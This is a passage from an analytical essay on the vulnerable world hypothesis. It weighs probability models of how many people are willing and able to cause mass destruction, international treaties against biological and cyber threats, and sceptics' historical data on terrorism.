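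These inputs are invented, but the example shows how a tiny share of willing people can produce a large risk. The result depends heavily on each factor. If only one person in a million were able to attack, the expected number of successes would fall to 0.0008, and the chance of at least one would be below 0.1 per cent. The risk also grows over time. If the original figures described a single year and nothing changed, the chance of getting through ten years without a successful attack would be about one in 3,000.

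John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, published a similar model while trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses two quantities: E, the number of actors able to end civilisation, and P, each actor's chance of doing so in a given year. The probability that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 / (E × P). In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021), a paper on priorities among existential risks, he gives an example in which each able person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation. The median survival time is 231 years with 3,000 such people and 23 years with 30,000.

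Sotos estimated how many people might one day have this ability by searching a database of medical research for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. About 180,000 author names appeared on five or more of them. With that many able people and the same one-in-a-million chance, the median survival time would be less than four years. These are people who could probably use a civilisation-ending genetic technique if somebody discovered one, and Sotos does not claim that anybody has. He counts people as able only if they can both obtain a civilisation-ending weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale, and by that test he puts the present number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

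Sotos explicitly assumes that his actors behave independently, and the 55 per cent figure depends on the same assumption. Suppose instead that all eight attackers follow one published method, which has a 10 per cent chance of working for all of them and otherwise works for none. The expected number of successes is still 0.8, but the chance of at least one success is only about 10 per cent. Shared obstacles therefore make a disaster less likely, but several attacks succeeding together more likely.

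The multiplication also treats ability and willingness as unrelated, so its result could be too high or too low. People who spend years training as biologists may have more to lose than most, and colleagues who would notice odd behaviour. But someone who already wants to destroy civilisation may study biology for that purpose. Sotos considers the extreme case, in which one able person is certain to act, however peaceful everyone else is.

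### Why halving the residual helps so little

One way to reduce the danger from people who want to destroy civilisation, the "apocalyptic residual", is to have fewer of them. Bostrom thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would more plausibly cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent than by half, because nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be, and therefore how many attackers it would take to destroy civilisation. If a new technology let an average person kill at least a million people, he would treat it as about equally likely that the person could kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

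Suppose that the number of attackers needed is between 1 and 100,000, with equal probability for each factor of ten, so that it is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10,000 and 100,000. A residual of 1,000 people would be enough in three of the five bands, so the chance of devastation is 60 per cent. With a residual of 500, the chance is 54 per cent. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000.

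In general, halving the residual lowers the chance by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) divided by the number of factors of ten in the range. That is 6 percentage points over five factors of ten and 10 over three. Bostrom's cases run from about 1,200 attackers down to one, or roughly three factors of ten. Bostrom and van der Merwe make the point without the mathematics in *How vulnerable is the world?*, an article for general readers. They argue that in many scenarios one person could devastate civilisation alone, so the risk stays high until almost nobody is left in the residual.

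This argument assumes that the residual is large enough to fall well inside the range. It does not hold when there are so few capable attackers that none may succeed. The table shows the effect of halving the number of willing people when a single success is enough.

| Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving the willing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 33% |
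| 8 | 99.97% | 98% |

In the top row, halving the number of willing people almost halves the risk, while in the bottom row it barely changes the risk. Bostrom has something like the bottom row in mind. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, belongs to a residual that no threat of punishment could deter. If the number of people both willing and able is closer to one than to thousands, efforts to change people's minds are worth much more than he suggests.

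Bostrom makes one exception. When a black ball first appears, it may be so hard to use that only specialists in certain laboratories could manage it. Screening job applicants at those laboratories could noticeably reduce the risk for a few years, giving governments time to prepare something more lasting.

Halving the share of people able to attack would have the same effect as halving the share willing to. But if a weapon needs a rare material that governments can guard, the number of people able to make it might drop a thousandfold, and nobody knows how to reduce people's willingness to commit mass murder by that much. Over a range of five orders of magnitude, a thousandfold drop could lower the chance of devastation by as much as 60 percentage points.

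### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom finds other general remedies inadequate. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Deterrence doesn't work on people who accept their own destruction, and guarding materials doesn't help if the weapon needs only glass and a battery. That leaves preventive policing and global governance, both far stronger than today's. His most extreme illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that films them continuously.

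He stops short of recommending this. He writes that the hypothesis gives a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. One such consideration is that a bad regime might take over a world government and nobody could then remove it. He says the strength of his reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he never gives that probability. Someone who puts it at 1 per cent has a much weaker reason to accept intrusive surveillance than someone who puts it at 50 per cent, even if both accept his account of how vulnerabilities work. He also says that nobody should be at all confident the hypothesis is false, which is compatible with thinking it more likely false than true.

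He suggests narrower measures for the near term, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. He warns that these would cover only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

The draft of Bostrom's paper looked for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance and said almost nothing about its drawbacks, on the ground that people already knew them. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that long-term thinking should turn up unfamiliar drawbacks too. He accepted that Bostrom had not claimed the world was vulnerable. But other people were saying that small groups could do more and more damage, and Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague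 of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had looked at the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

The lack of a trend is a good reason to doubt that the danger is already growing, but a weaker reason to doubt the hypothesis, because a black ball could arrive suddenly. Only 12 years passed between Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" and the bombing of Hiroshima.

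## The argument that no state can defend itself alone

A state that policed its own territory perfectly could still suffer an attack that somebody prepared abroad. Blum and Bostrom both conclude that there are dangers no state can deal with by itself. Neither of them sets the reasoning out formally, but it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers can prepare and launch an attack from any state's territory.
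2. A state can police only its own territory.
3. Some harms spread to every country, wherever they start.
4. Once such a harm arrives, a state cannot protect its people well enough.
5. Therefore, each state's safety depends on how well all the others police their territory, and especially on the least careful of them.

The conclusion depends on the premise that a state cannot adequately protect its citizens once a threat has arrived. A country that could vaccinate everyone within a week would have little reason to care how foreign governments supervise their laboratories.

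### Cooperation or force

Blum expects the new weapons to make governments need more help from one another in finding, stopping and punishing attackers, since no state can police everyone in the world. Governments might harmonise their laws, share intelligence or even set up a multinational police force with enforcement powers. But Blum also expects that when attackers live in a country that can't or won't act against them, other governments will be tempted to act there themselves.

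Some governments already claim a right to use force against an armed group in another country, without that country's consent, if its government is unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. The United States cited this "unable or unwilling" doctrine to the UN Security Council in September 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria. Lawyers still dispute whether international law allows such force. Blum expects the states most able to project force abroad to shape the rule, which suggests that weaker states will have little say.

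Military force works poorly against dispersed threats. An air force has to find attackers before it can bomb them, and by Blum's own argument, new weapons will make them harder to find. Bombing can't contain a virus after its release, and few governments would bomb a laboratory in a country with nuclear weapons. The doctrine therefore works mainly against weak states, but the most capable attackers may be elsewhere, as Aum Shinrikyo was when it made its nerve gas in Japan.

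Blum also thinks states should have greater duties to one another. Under her proposal, they would be responsible for harm that spreads from their territory, and richer states would help weaker ones build working police forces. When she wrote, 35 of 194 states were in the "high alert" category of an index of failed and fragile states. She thinks helping such states is clearly in rich countries' interest, whether or not it is also their moral duty.

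Bostrom's version has higher stakes, since a single release in his "bio-doom" case could kill billions. He argues that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to lack nearly perfect safeguards, whether continuous surveillance of its citizens or something equally effective. Even an otherwise admirably governed state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would in his view be comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Blum is mostly concerned with governments too weak to police their people or uninterested in doing so, whereas Bostrom's example could be a prosperous democracy.

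Bostrom concludes that the world would need an institution able to make every state comply. Under his hypothesis, a single superpower would also be enough if it were dominant enough to impose safeguards on every other state in an emergency. That would apply the "unable or unwilling" doctrine on a global scale. Whether such a power would be desirable is a separate question.

### Weakest-link goods

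Economists call protection a weakest-link public good when it is only as good as its worst part. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds a section of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so if the landowners build to heights x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the island's protection is min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ). With many other public goods, the contributions add up, as when countries cut their carbon emissions.

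A country can let others cut emissions and still enjoy most of the benefit, but a landowner who neglects his section of the wall floods his own land too. Hirshleifer therefore expected much less free riding with weakest-link goods such as the wall. But nobody gains by building higher than the lowest section, so if the landowners expect one neighbour to build nothing, they have no reason to build anything either.

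Scott Barrett, another economist, applied the idea to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One of his main examples is smallpox, whose last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. As long as the virus circulated in one country, the others had to keep vaccinating or risk its return, so rich countries had a selfish reason to help pay for vaccination in poor ones. The eradication of smallpox is good evidence that states can solve a weakest-link problem without a world government. But the last countries to eliminate it were mostly poor or at war, and few governments wanted to keep the disease. The campaign also ended, whereas states would have to prevent attacks indefinitely.

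### An example with 193 states

Suppose somebody invents a contagious weapon, and each of the 193 member states of the United Nations has a 99 per cent chance of preventing everyone on its territory from releasing it over the next ten years. If the states succeed or fail independently, the chance that none of them fails is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14 per cent. If each state is 99.9 per cent reliable, that chance rises to about 82 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, each state would need to be about 99.995 per cent reliable.

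A single state can do very little to improve the chance that none of the 193 fails. If all are 99 per cent reliable and one becomes perfectly reliable, the chance rises only from 14.4 to 14.5 per cent. One careless state can reduce it much more. If all 193 are 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance is 82 per cent, but it falls to 41 per cent if one of them is only 50 per cent reliable.

Every state's reliability affects how well people are protected, so protection is not a pure weakest-link good, which would depend only on the least reliable state. It becomes one if attackers can choose where to work, because they would all go to the least reliable state, and stricter policing elsewhere would not stop them.

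The example exaggerates how helpless states are, because it treats Tuvalu and the United States as equally likely sources of an attack. The danger depends on how many people are willing and able to attack and how well they are policed, so merging all 193 states under one government would reduce the risk only if policing improved. If a quarter of the people able to make the weapon lived in one country, and were as likely as the others to use it, perfect policing there would prevent about a quarter of the expected attacks. Together, a few scientifically advanced states could therefore remove most of the danger, as long as the necessary skills and equipment stayed concentrated there and attackers couldn't move elsewhere. States that rely on similar safeguards may also fail together, which would raise the chance that none fails above 14 per cent.

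### Which harms cross every border

A contagious disease fits the argument best, because travellers can carry it abroad before they feel ill. Closing borders can still help a little. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and kept Covid-19 largely out until most of its adults had been vaccinated. But New Zealand is a remote group of islands, and it relied on vaccines that companies abroad developed within a year. A country with long land borders would find it much harder to keep a disease out, and no country could stay closed indefinitely without serious harm. Some biological weapons, such as anthrax, hardly ever spread from person to person, so an attack with one would mostly harm people near the release.

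Armed drones fit this argument less well. A drone harms people close to it, so a government can protect an airport against drones from any country by installing detectors and jammers around it. A country that can afford good defences therefore doesn't depend on the least careful state for its safety, though its defences may lead attackers to choose less protected targets in neighbouring countries.

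For computer attacks, the premise about territory holds very well, but the one about protection is weak. A hacker can attack a power company from another continent, where police from the company's country have no authority. But the company can keep its control systems off the internet and store backups, which work wherever the hacker lives. The WannaCry worm reached about 150 countries in May 2017, but it could not infect computers through its usual route if their owners had installed an update Microsoft had released two months earlier.

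The conclusion that no state can defend itself alone therefore applies only to a small class of harms, most clearly contagious disease. For drones and hacking, the argument supports the weaker conclusion that states need one another's help to catch attackers abroad. This is still a problem for the moderate claim, for example when a blackmailer works from another country.

Blum says a state acting alone can regulate and monitor dangerous technologies, develop defences, and track and punish offenders. It can also guard against disease by supervising its own laboratories, watching for outbreaks, and stockpiling masks and medicines. If its companies supply most of the world's specialised equipment, it can bar them from selling to careless buyers, which gives it some influence over laboratories abroad. Blum thinks such regulation has only ever been partly effective, and she quotes the lawyer Joel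 Brenner's remark about computer security that "law is chasing reality, not shaping it".

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the international agreement closest to Bostrom's example. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and has 189 member states. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told negotiators in Geneva on 7 December 2026 that the convention provides no way to verify compliance.

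Under the convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can consult it or ask the Security Council to investigate (United Nations, 2025). Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia asked for an investigation into its allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and only Russia and China voted for it. The convention also commits its members to help a state that a violation has put in danger, though this help would come after the harm had begun.

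Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but the talks stopped in 2001. In 2022 the members set up a new working group, which decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports on the August talks, says delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft, though all of this is provisional until they accept the whole document. They were still arguing about whether any verification measures could be legally binding, and the draft would only create another group to discuss verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a further dispute over when states may restrict exports of biological materials and technology. The last five days of talks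 began on 7 December, and a conference of all the members is due to consider the results in 2027.

CBW Events credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. Verification would help expose states that cheat, but inspectors who visit large facilities would probably miss a few people working in a rented room. Article IV is more important against such small groups because it requires each member to prevent biological weapons development on its own territory. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 places a similar duty on all states regarding private groups. Under these rules, every state must maintain its section of Hirshleifer's wall, but no international inspector has the right to check how well it does so.

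### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

World Health Organization members adopted a Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). The United States took no part in the final negotiations, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Each party to the agreement would improve its disease surveillance and pandemic prevention (WHO 2025). Laboratory safety and security is one of the ten measures listed, all of which are "subject to the availability of resources".

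The agreement would not give anyone the power to compel or punish a careless state. A "non-punitive" mechanism would review what countries had done and make non-binding recommendations. The text also rules out any WHO authority to change national laws or order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans.

No state can sign the Pandemic Agreement yet. Countries must first finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them, and they missed their original deadline of May 2026. In November they aimed to have it ready for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications. If it works, countries should detect outbreaks sooner and share vaccines more fairly. That would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate,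 but the agreement would do much less to stop somebody from releasing a pathogen.

### The UN cybercrime convention

The UN General Assembly adopted a Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. According to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*, members would criminalize a common set of acts, share electronic evidence and keep contacts available around the clock. Seventy-two countries signed the convention at the opening ceremony in October 2025. It needs 40 parties to enter into force, according to UNODC, the UN office responsible for it. In November 2026, Anjum and Abdalla called the convention untested in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* and noted that governments had not agreed on the rules for the conference that is to oversee it.

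The convention addresses a real gap, because police often need evidence from a computer in another country to identify a hacker. Many states already cooperate under the older Budapest Convention, which had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Neither Russia nor China belongs to it. Russia proposed the new convention and plans to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’* (2026), but its constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

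Other states have also opted out of particular duties. Qatar, for example, rejects three articles on online sexual abuse of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The convention will probably help most where the police on both sides already want to cooperate, and least in the havens that worry Wittes and Blum. Critics also fear that governments will misuse the convention. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, warns that a UN meeting in January 2027 on a possible additional protocol will give Russia another chance to promote state control of information.

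### Whether cooperation would come in time

International cooperation is therefore weakest at preventing contagious attacks, where states most depend on one another. Bostrom doubts that governments would do better if the danger were more obvious, because everyone accepted the danger of nuclear war and decades of effort still brought only limited disarmament. He also points out that countries can take years to negotiate an agreement, and that one may change its mind while the others wait for a holdout. A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Governments might also face Szilard's dilemma over how to explain the danger.

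The Pandemic Agreement supports his point about timing. Covid-19 appeared in late 2019 and killed millions of people, and no government had to keep the danger secret. Even if the negotiators meet their new deadline, the first country will sign more than seven years after the first cases.

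## The sceptics' case: few people want mass destruction, and it has stayed rare

The slow pace of diplomacy matters only if someone is likely to attempt the attacks it is meant to prevent. Sceptics point out that dangerous knowledge and materials have been spreading for decades, yet attacks that kill thousands of people are still extremely rare. They conclude that hardly anyone wants to commit murder on that scale, and that the few who do seldom have the skill.

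### The historical record

Most terrorist attacks kill nobody. Only about 1 per cent kill 25 people or more, according to Live Science's *New Database Debunks Terrorism Myths*, which described early figures from the Global Terrorism Database of attacks by non-state actors since 1970. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites an index in which countries already in conflict account for about nine in ten attacks and 98 per cent of deaths. People in peaceful countries still get most of the protection that Hobbes's bargain promises.

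Attackers rarely use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear means. *Uso de armas de destruição em massa em atentados terroristas (1970-2017)*, a Brazilian master's thesis (Toledo, 2019), counted 433 such attacks in the Global Terrorism Database. The database holds more than 200,000 attacks, according to *CBRNe* (2021), an article by the protective-suit maker Ouvry. Such attacks therefore make up roughly 0.2 per cent of the total, though the two counts may cover slightly different periods.

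Many of these attacks were crude. In *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025) found 353 chemical attacks in the same database, about one in seven of them with acid. The yearly number peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five in 2020 and 2021, but nobody has established why it fell.

A second database covers only unconventional weapons and includes plots and threats as well as attacks. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, counted 565 events and 980 deaths in it between 1990 and 2020. Some events involved more than one type of weapon, so the rows below overlap.

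| Type | Events | Deaths | Deaths per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 2.22 |
| Biological | 123 | 19 | 0.15 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 |

About two-thirds of the biological events involved ricin, anthrax or botulinum toxin, which hardly ever spread from person to person. There are therefore few known attempts to start an epidemic, the kind of attack that matters most for the strong claim. The database has grown slowly since. It held 593 events up to 2024, according to the *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite*, a report from START, the terrorism research consortium that maintains it. Attacks on the nuclear industry have also done little harm. *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry* lists 91 between 1970 and 2020, with 19 deaths.

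These figures are better evidence about political violence than about everyone who might want to kill on a large scale. Our World in Data's *Share of deaths from terrorism* explains that the Global Terrorism Database leaves out non-political violence, including most American school shootings. The database that Tin and colleagues used leaves out purely criminal acts. Somebody who released a pathogen out of despair, or to see what would happen, might not appear in either database.

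The rarity of unconventional attacks is a problem for Blum's argument, and she admits that she has no good answer to this "(happy) conundrum". The attacks may be much harder than public commentary suggests, in which case new technology could make them more common. Or very few people may want to carry them out, in which case easier access would matter less. The police may also be stopping more plots than the public hears about, which would mean that existing states protect people better than she fears.

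### Threat inflation

The political scientist John Mueller has made the best-known case that officials and commentators exaggerate terrorist threats. In *Overblown* (2006), he pointed out that international terrorism had killed about as many Americans since the late 1960s as lightning, even counting the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argued that politicians, security agencies, contractors and journalists all gain from alarming the public. An official may lose his job for dismissing a danger that turns out to be real, but suffers little for predicting a disaster that never comes.

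In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), Mueller listed about 20 obstacles a terrorist group would have to overcome to acquire a nuclear bomb and set it off. If the group had an even chance at each, its chance of overcoming all 20 would be about one in a million. If it had a one-in-three chance at each, its overall chance would be about one in 3.5 billion.

This multiplication treats the obstacles as unrelated, but a group competent enough to get past the first ten would probably have a better than even chance at the next. The result also depends heavily on the number of obstacles. If a new technology removed ten, the chance would rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. Mueller's argument is strong against claims that terrorists will soon build a bomb with existing methods, but much weaker against Bostrom, who asks what would happen if somebody discovered an easier method.

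Mueller's point about incentives is a good reason to distrust official warnings, though it can't show how large the danger is. It also applies less well to Bostrom and Nielsen, who describe inventions nobody has made and admit they don't know whether anyone ever will.

### Why averages can mislead

The comparison with lightning assumes that past deaths are a good guide to future ones. This is reasonable for lightning, because no single strike kills thousands of people, but terrorist attacks vary far more in size. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) records 2,749 deaths in the 2001 attack on New York and about 500 in the next deadliest attack in its data, the 2007 truck bombings at Sinjar in Iraq.

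Clauset and Woodard asked whether an attack that large was a freak event. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed the one on New York, and fitted several curves to the attacks that had killed ten people or more. They resampled the data thousands of times to see how much the fit depended on a few large attacks. Depending on the curve, they estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack of that size somewhere in the world during those 40 years. On these estimates the attack was unlikely but not extraordinary, and anyone who looked only at typical attacks would have missed the danger.

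Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because very large events are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest. In one of Clauset and Woodard's fits, an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. For international attacks, where attacker and target come from different countries, it is only about 8.5 times as rare. A few huge attacks then account for most of the expected deaths, so the average death toll over a quiet period will usually underestimate the long-run average. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* likewise warns that models with thin tails would dramatically underestimate future casualties.

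Clauset and Woodard also forecast a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 between 2012 and 2021, if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year. By most counts there was none. The worst attack of those years, the Islamic State's massacre of captured cadets at Camp Speicher in Iraq in 2014, killed up to 1,700 people. A decade without an attack on the scale of September 11 fits the forecast, which put the chance of one below 50 per cent.

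The heavy tail supports the moderate claim much more than the strong one. If the curve for all attacks continued far beyond the data, the chance of an attack killing a million people would be about one in 7,000 per decade. For Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, it would be about one in 150 million. The curve is not reliable that far out, and Clauset and Woodard assume that the causes of terrorism stay roughly the same. Still, on this calculation, past violence gives little reason to expect civilisational devastation, even with its rare extremes included. Anyone who expects it has to argue that future weapons will be different in kind.

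### What violent groups want

Most violent groups could not achieve their aims by destroying civilisation. Torres (2016) points out that nationalists, separatists and Marxists all have aims that depend on humanity surviving. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone, including the people who lived there. Governments can also bargain with people who want something specific, as the British government eventually did with the IRA.

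This argument rules out the end of the world more convincingly than it rules out thousands of deaths, since the September 11 hijackers also had political aims. A more general restraint is that many groups rely on local people for recruits, money and shelter. Kempkey and colleagues note that indiscriminate killing could alienate these supporters. In August 1998 the Real IRA, a splinter group, killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh. The public was so angry that the group declared a ceasefire within weeks, although it later resumed its attacks.

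Blum cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that technology, trade and globalisation have made people more reasonable and more averse to violence. If Pinker is right, fewer people may want to use dangerous weapons by the time such weapons are easy to get. But Blum expects the weapons to spread well before most of the world becomes that peaceful.

Sceptics have a harder time with people who have no constituency to lose. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, describe three sets of beliefs that could lead a group to seek the destruction of humanity or civilisation:

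- Some religious and UFO-inspired movements believe that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a group that tried to bring this about.
- Some radical environmentalists think other species can flourish only if humans disappear, or at least if civilisation does. A group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries.
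- Strong negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering is what matters, which could in theory make it right to end all life painlessly. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted this view.

Very few believers in any of these doctrines become killers. Many religious groups that expect the apocalypse are content to wait for it. Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples include Heaven's Gate, 39 of whose members acted on their beliefs in 1997 by killing themselves, but nobody else. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists will cause extinction or global collapse in the near to medium term. Bostrom's threshold is lower and includes a disaster that kills 15 per cent of humanity, which could be more likely than the outcomes they assessed.

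### How large the apocalyptic residual is

Kallenborn and Ackerman say only that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, whereas Bostrom considers a residual of more than 8,000 plausible. Neither figure comes from a count. In the earlier example of expected attacks, 8,000 willing people produced 0.8 expected successes, so eight would produce 0.0008.

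The number of past attacks doesn't show how many people want mass destruction, because some people might act only if acting were easy. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button would kill millions of people. No such button existed, so a count of attacks would not include him. He may also have been exaggerating, as people often do about hypothetical situations.

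The few people who want mass destruction are more dangerous if they can work alone. A group that wants to destroy civilisation needs several people who share a very unusual ideology, and any of them may change their mind or talk to the police. Kallenborn and Ackerman find this reassuring because such an attack is currently much harder for an individual than for a group. The difficulty of finding four like-minded partners would provide real protection in Bostrom's "bio-doom" case, which takes five people working for a year, but none against a weapon that one person could make.

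### Whether skill and the wish to destroy go together

Even if thousands of people want to destroy civilisation, they may not know how. In the earlier example, people able to do it were as likely to be willing as anyone else. If they are instead ten times less likely, so that one in ten million of them is willing, the expected number of successes falls from 0.8 to 0.08, and the chance of at least one success falls from about 55 per cent to about 8 per cent.

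There is some evidence that people with both dangerous skills and extreme beliefs usually don't carry out attacks. Kempkey and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer on Western jihadists who went abroad to fight. They had combat experience and a violent ideology, yet no more than one in nine came home and joined a plot there. Plots that involved these returnees were more likely to kill than plots that didn't.

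The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, are the most troubling case for sceptics. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A later review by the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, neither years of specialist work nor security checks kept a dangerous person away from anthrax. But some of the letters told their readers to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

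Aum Shinrikyo failed repeatedly with biological weapons but succeeded in carrying out a nerve gas attack in Tokyo. According to Tin and colleagues, a man with a master's degree in organic chemistry led the work behind that attack. Even if most chemists would refuse to help, a group that wants to cause mass destruction can gain the skills it lacks by recruiting one who is willing.

One skilled attacker may also be enough, so a strong tendency for skilled people to be harmless might only delay a disaster. If the 8 per cent in the example were the chance for a single year, the chance over ten years would be about 55 per cent again. It would also reach that level within one year if the number of able people rose from 8 million to 80 million. Sceptics therefore need to show that skilled people will remain unwilling even when far more people have the skill. Those who gain it later may also be different,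 because they could follow simple instructions at home without the colleagues and career that come with ten years in a laboratory.

AI could weaken the protection further. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a plotter who asks another person for help risks exposure, whereas an AI system can answer questions and adapt a plan without anyone else knowing. They still rate a near-term increase in attempted catastrophic attacks as only a "realistic possibility" (40 to 50 per cent on the British intelligence scale they use), because attackers also need motivation and organisation. They think an increase is likely as AI systems become able to do more of the work themselves. Neither judgement covers the size of the increase.

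### Restraint or lack of means

Kempkey and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the rate of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of each success. A low death toll could come from a low value for any of these, though sceptics tend to take it as a sign that few people want mass destruction. The 123 biological events in Tin and colleagues' data killed only 19 people, which suggests that failure and empty threats partly explain the low toll. Kallenborn and Ackerman also find that the groups that wanted to destroy humanity had ambitions far beyond their abilities.

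When a useful weapon becomes cheap, violent groups can adopt it quickly. Kempkey and colleagues report that Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The 2020 figure was a poor guide to how much cartels would later use drones. The increase supports Blum's fears about ordinary criminals using drones. It is much weaker evidence about mass destruction, because cartels want to make money and mass destruction would not help them do that.

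The record is also short. If a type of disaster has never happened in 80 years, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on its yearly chance at about 3 divided by 80, or one in 27. At that rate, the chance of a disaster in the next 50 years would be about 85 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 80 years without a disaster are not enough on their own to show that. If small groups have had the relevant technology for only 15 years, the upper limit rises to one in five per year.

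The shortness of the record is also weak evidence for the vulnerable-world argument, because the same point could be made about any disaster that has never happened, including many that never will. But it does mean that sceptics can't treat the absence of an event as proof that the event is nearly impossible.

### The Friendly World Hypothesis

The most general sceptical view is Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis, that capabilities like those Bostrom fears are extremely unlikely ever to appear. The world could be friendly in this sense because such weapons are impossible or remain very hard to make, because defences keep up, or because almost nobody would use them.

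As worded, Nielsen's hypothesis and Bostrom's could both be true. Suppose a future technology made it nearly certain that a fifth of humanity would die, but civilisation survived. Bostrom's hypothesis would be correct, because the deaths would exceed his threshold. Nielsen's could also be correct, because he wrote of civilisation being "extinguished". The two conflict only if they use the same threshold, and even then they leave a large middle ground, where a technology makes devastation fairly likely but not almost certain.

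For most of his life Nielsen implicitly believed in a friendly world. He thinks this was sensible when people found it very difficult to cause even medium-scale destruction, but a century of physics and biology has made him doubt it. He also thinks people's views depend on their training. Physicists and biologists have often seen simple rules produce startling effects, such as nuclear chain reactions, so they may find it easier than economists do to imagine a cheap way to cause catastrophe.

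One argument for a friendly world is that if an easy way to cause a catastrophe existed, someone would have stumbled on it by now, or it would have occurred naturally. People have applied this reasoning to ice-nine, the fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. It has not formed naturally in billions of years. Nielsen replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a minute fraction of the arrangements have occurred by chance. People who understood water well would not have to search at random. New weapons have usually come from directed search, so a long history without accidents is weak evidence about what scientists might find on purpose.

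Nielsen also recalls Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry and who insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Well-informed sceptics can therefore be wrong about a new weapon, as can well-informed alarmists such as Joy, who was wrong about the timing of molecular assemblers.

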